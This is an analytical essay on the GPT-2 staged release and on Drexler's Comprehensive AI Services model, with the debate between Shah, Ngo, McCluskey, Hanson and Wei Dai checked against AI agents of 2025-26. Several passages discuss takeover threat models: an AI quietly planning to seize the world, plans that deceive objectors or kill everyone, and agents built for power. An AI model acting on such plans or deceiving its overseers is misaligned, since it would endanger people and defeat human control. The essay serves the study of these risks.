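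For a while, the idea seemed to catch on. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its own models. OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations. Solaiman and colleagues called for better ways to weigh the risks of publication, easier sharing of unreleased models, and more communication between laboratories. They had mostly been unable to find out how other groups' replications were going. The Brown students contacted GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no useful answer.

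In AN #94, in April 2020, Shah summarised a post about why scientists share their work. In one model, the first group to make a discovery gets all the credit. Sharing information helps every group get there sooner, so they all benefit if it doesn't change anyone's chance of being first. But a group that would lose its lead by sharing has a reason to keep quiet. The post suggested that AI developers might therefore share safety research, which probably doesn't affect who wins, and keep quiet about how to make systems more capable. Shah enjoyed the post and observed that industry is often more secretive than academia. He thought that anyone who wanted to make one more like the other should first understand the incentives of both. He did not mention GPT-2 or say which of the two should change.

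Withholding GPT-2 is easier to justify as practice for later releases than as protection against misuse. The nine-month delay did little lasting harm to research, and it gave OpenAI and others experience in testing a model for misuse before releasing it. It would have done more harm if researchers had come to see every such warning as publicity. In 2024, Jack Clark, who had helped write OpenAI's original announcement, compared forecasting to financial trading, where you can have the right idea about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

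With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI moved from staged release to an online service. Customers could use the model while the company kept the weights (the trained parameters), watched for misuse and could cut off users. OpenAI has kept its most capable models behind such services ever since. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* studied both staged release and this kind of service as attempts to govern how AI researchers share their work. No one could withhold a model like GPT-2 for long today, because Karpathy can now train one that scores higher in about three hours for $73.

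In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. A company cannot take back public weights or stop people from fine-tuning them, so before the release OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, much as the Middlebury researchers had trained GPT-2 on extremist writing. It released both models after finding that even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either field.

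## What did Drexler's report argue, and how far did Shah agree?

Drexler argued that AI could outperform people at every task without anyone building a machine that pursues goals of its own. Shah broadly accepted this account of how AI would develop, but he expected that unified systems would eventually beat collections of specialised ones. By 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI research, much as Drexler had predicted, but general-purpose models were doing that work, which fits Shah's criticism better.

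### From automated research to general intelligence

Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in the office next to Nick Bostrom's. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had explored the danger of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that can pursue goals across all domains. In the standard scenario, the agent repeatedly improves its own design, getting better at doing so each time, until nobody can control it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) agreed that AI progress might one day accelerate itself this quickly, but he thought this could happen without an agent.

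AI comes from research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training algorithms and writing tests. Drexler's argument about those tasks has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore automate and speed up all of AI research.

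Drexler assumed the first step for the sake of argument, and anyone who doubts that machines can replace human insight will reject it. He himself expected fundamental innovations to depend on people "for some time to come". But even partial automation would help. By 2017, researchers were using programs to search for better network designs and training methods, and testing human ideas faster speeds up later research.

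Each improvement gives researchers better tools for making the next one. This is recursive technological improvement, and it does not require any system to rewrite itself. Nor does any of the tasks require a machine that can do everything. Drexler thought that combining all the tasks in one autonomous agent would be harder than automating them separately and would bring no advantage.

The research process produces services, which are AI systems that each deliver bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Developing a new service is also a task, so there can be a service for that too. Once that service exists, people can get a system for any job they want done, and the services are generally intelligent as a collection even if no single one is. People could by then build an AGI agent if they wished, but the services would already do anything useful it could offer.

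Drexler's main example of a safe service was language translation. A translation system takes in one text and produces another, and then its task is finished. Broad knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering would improve its translations, and that knowledge could become superhuman. But if developers train the system to be both accurate and efficient, it will use its computing power to translate the text, because planning how to acquire more computers would make it worse at translation.

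He also separated learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, she could still solve hard problems. Developers can do something similar with AI by training a system, then testing and releasing a fixed version that doesn't learn while people use it.

### The dangers that would remain

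Drexler thought this path made a runaway agent less likely. Bostrom had argued that almost any open-ended goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and protect itself. A system with a small job and a deadline has no such reasons, however clever it is. People could also have some services propose plans and others look for flaws in them. If somebody built a dangerous agent later, advanced security services might contain it.

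He expected more familiar dangers, such as unpredictable failures, crime, destabilising weapons and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people thought, and perhaps in worse forms. Services could help people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build. Even if no service sought power, the organisations using them might. Drexler also admitted that there was "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", in a passage that Peter McCluskey quoted in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). Much of the safety in his model therefore comes from people having little reason to build unsafe agents.

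### What Shah accepted and what he doubted

Shah's entry in Alignment Newsletter #40 was short and favourable. He wrote that Drexler's work had long informed his views and that he broadly accepted its general view. He was unsure how it should change research. For example, developers would need preference learning, which teaches a system what people want, for services as much as for agents. He left his criticisms out of the newsletter and put them in a longer post.

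In that post, which has the same title as the report, Shah (2019) mainly objected that structured systems tend to lose to systems trained end to end. Suppose a company wants a robot to pick up a cup. It can build one component to find the cup in a camera image, another to plan the arm's path and a third to run the motors. Or it can train a single network end to end to turn the image directly into motor commands. Shah observed that end-to-end training had outperformed structured systems in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics.

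Shah agreed that services would come first, since structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a monolithic AGI agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one. Companies would then have a good commercial reason to build it, and Drexler's argument that agents add nothing would fail.

Shah was also less reassured by the separation of learning from competence, because a system that has finished training may still learn or plan while in use, for instance if it has an external memory. Two years later he felt this more strongly. He wrote in a comment that an AI system would not have to practise taking over the world and fail first. It could make a plan, read textbooks on whatever the plan required, and wait until it was confident of success.

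Drexler answered the main criticism by email, and Shah posted extracts below his own post. Drexler argued that a unified agent seems simpler and more flexible only because people imagine its workings inside "a conceptually opaque box". Whatever lets the agent combine its skills could presumably also connect separate services. Drexler also thought that end-to-end training suits particular tasks, while general intelligence covers many tasks with little in common. For example, organic synthesis has few direct links with ancient Greek, so a system gains little from integrating them closely. Shah suspected that the links seem sparse only because human minds are limited, but he did not know how to argue for this.

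After the exchange, Shah separated two predictions that he had treated as one. He still thought that opaque, integrated systems would gradually replace modular ones as data, computing power and model size grew. But he now found it plausible that even an integrated system would specialise in bounded tasks and not search widely for long-term plans. His remaining worry was that training might accidentally produce a system with goals of its own.

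A commenter called jvmncs suggested a compromise. Several services, such as translation and a keyboard's auto-correction, could share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed that this was possible, but he thought people would find the shared model harder and harder to understand. CAIS relies on people being able to see what passes between services.

### Would someone build an agent to seize power?

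Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned Drexler's argument that responsible people could use advanced services to prepare strong defences before any AGI agent appeared. Wei Dai asked why they would have time, since someone might wire existing services together into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as it became possible. Drexler thought that agents offered no compelling value. But if an agent might let its owner take over the world before the defences were ready, Wei Dai asked, "isn't that a compelling motivation by itself for many people?"

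Shah guessed that Drexler would say the agent could not take over, because it would be little more capable than the services around it. Wei Dai replied that Drexler would then have had no need for a whole section on defending against such agents. Shah also argued that existing methods produced systems that looked only a limited time ahead, so an agent with very long-term plans might be hard to build. He added that people could get much of the benefit by having one service spend an hour making a plan and another carry out the next step.

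Wei Dai pointed out that a plan to cure cancer might still involve killing everyone, or deceiving the people who would object. Shah conceded that he had been wrong to rule this out. The dangerous aims would then be in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He felt this was easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why. He agreed that Drexler's arguments on timing were not strong enough to convince everyone.

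Wei Dai's objection holds even if Drexler is right about efficiency. Services may be the best way to run a hospital or a bank, but that will not deter someone who wants an agent for the power it could bring.

### Ngo, McCluskey and Hanson

Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. In *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019), he summed up his doubts by saying that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing.

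Drexler's best reply is that a service can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job, as translation shows. A single service could understand the ideas and write the essay. This answers the example but brings back the first half of the dilemma, because a service that powerful would need careful checking.

Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process for efficiency. Shareholders have no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy. The company might end up as one automated system with the goal of maximising shareholder value. Drexler told Ngo that he considered this dangerous, and more relevant than other threats. In the report, though, he argued that leaders have little incentive to give up strategic decisions, since these matter more than tactical ones, are less urgent, and leave time to evaluate advice. That argument is persuasive as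 long as human judgement still adds something, but Ngo was asking about the time after it no longer does.

Even if services came first, Ngo thought technical researchers should focus on agents, because agents were more likely to cause a catastrophe. For illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. He acknowledged that the conclusion would change if the risks from services were much easier to reduce.

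McCluskey saw a precedent in Drexler's earlier career. Drexler had first described nanotechnology in terms of machines that copy themselves. After people worried that they might spread out of control, he recommended factories in which no single machine could reproduce. Developers had an obvious reason to prefer the factories, which were safer and had few drawbacks, but McCluskey found the incentives in AI less clear.

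Drexler wanted people to divide a goal such as curing cancer into smaller ones that they could check. McCluskey thought the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months. Drexler answered that guidance is part of making a useful product, and that the basic research that sets the overall pace needs little of it. A large company that has to sell its treatment to doctors should be satisfied with this answer, but the poorly funded start-up that McCluskey had in mind is less likely to be restrained by it and might gamble on an agent to catch up. McCluskey was about 50% confident that CAIS, with normal vigilance from developers, would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe.

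The economist Robin Hanson thought all three critics were too quick to expect unified systems. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019), he compared them to Marx and Engels, who had expected a few giant firms to take over the economy. Firms make some things themselves, especially when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, buying from others is usually more efficient, so most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson argued that software also needs more internal structure as its scope grows. He wanted governments to address any danger from large AI firms by removing rules that favour size, such as regulations with high fixed costs.

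Drexler did not need to go as far as Hanson, because he thought automated research was compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. A few dominant companies would therefore not refute his model if they still organised AI as services. Hanson's comparison also has a weakness, because people specialise partly for lack of time to learn every profession, while a company can train one model on all of them and run as many copies as it can afford.

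### The model against the AI of 2025 and 2026

Companies have done just that with GPT-2's successors. This counts against Drexler's expectation that different services would come from substantially different systems, and supports Shah's view that learning everything together would help. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems, and that language models made general agents look easier to build than he had thought. Of the proposals in the 2019 discussion, jvmncs's shared language model comes closest to what happened.

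Drexler has since put more weight on how people organise AI. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes current AI as "a pool of resources, not a creature", because developers combine models into larger systems and run many copies in different roles. He recommends that competing models propose plans, people choose which plans to use, and AI systems with fixed budgets and limited authority carry them out while other systems watch for problems. He still sees deception, human misuse and systems that cheat on their objectives as real risks, but as problems of engineering and governance.

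This is a reasonable defence of CAIS, but the version it defends offers less safety than the original. Unlike a system that has only ever learned to translate, a general model working as a translator may be able to hack a bank, so its safety depends on its training and on the limits people place around it.

Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026) describes setting several research agents to work before a hike. They read thousands of papers and wrote reports on subjects from solar panel prices to seatbelts. He thought each report would have taken him about a week. On another day, Claude copied his newsletter archive and built a search system for it in under an hour. A year earlier, Claude could do the separate steps but not put them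 together.

These jobs fit Drexler's definition of a service, since Clark chose each task and the work ended with a product. But Claude planned and carried out the second job itself, with occasional checks from Clark, so one general-purpose system did most of the coordination that CAIS assigns to a network of services. Clark also feels guilty when he plays with his toddler without first giving an AI system a task, and he expects to build "lieutenant agents" that will hand out work while he sleeps. He is an enthusiast who works for an AI company, so his habits may not be typical. Still, this is the pressure to remove people that Ngo predicted, and Clark gave in to it without a competitor forcing him to.

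The evidence on automated research is better for Drexler. His *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an early example. Researchers once had to work out by hand the formulas for adjusting each kind of neural network, until software such as Theano did it for them and opened the field to many more people. AI systems now do much larger parts of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. The evidence it gives comes from public benchmarks and from internal data that outsiders can't easily check.

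This supports the central argument of CAIS. People are automating AI research piece by piece, and progress is accelerating without a system that rewrites itself. But Drexler also wrote that general-purpose, self-transforming agents would be products of AI development rather than components of it. Claude does not transform itself, but it is a general-purpose product that now does part of the research. Anthropic says the trend could lead to a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, though that has not happened yet. Such a system could raise the old worry about whether anyone could check what it had built, even if it never changed itself.

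Drexler expected broad, superhuman services to come before powerful agents, which would improve safety by giving people time to build defences with those services. Instead, capable agents have arrived before AI can do AI research on its own. That makes the time to prepare look shorter, as Wei Dai feared. However, today's agents mostly work on tasks people give them and are not yet the AGI agents Drexler had in mind.

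McCluskey proposed a warning sign for the next step. If developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete, he wrote, experts should conclude that the risk was high and that something was wrong with CAIS. An agent that writes a report on seatbelts still has a narrow goal, but a lieutenant that decides for itself what other agents should do overnight would be much closer to having a broad one.
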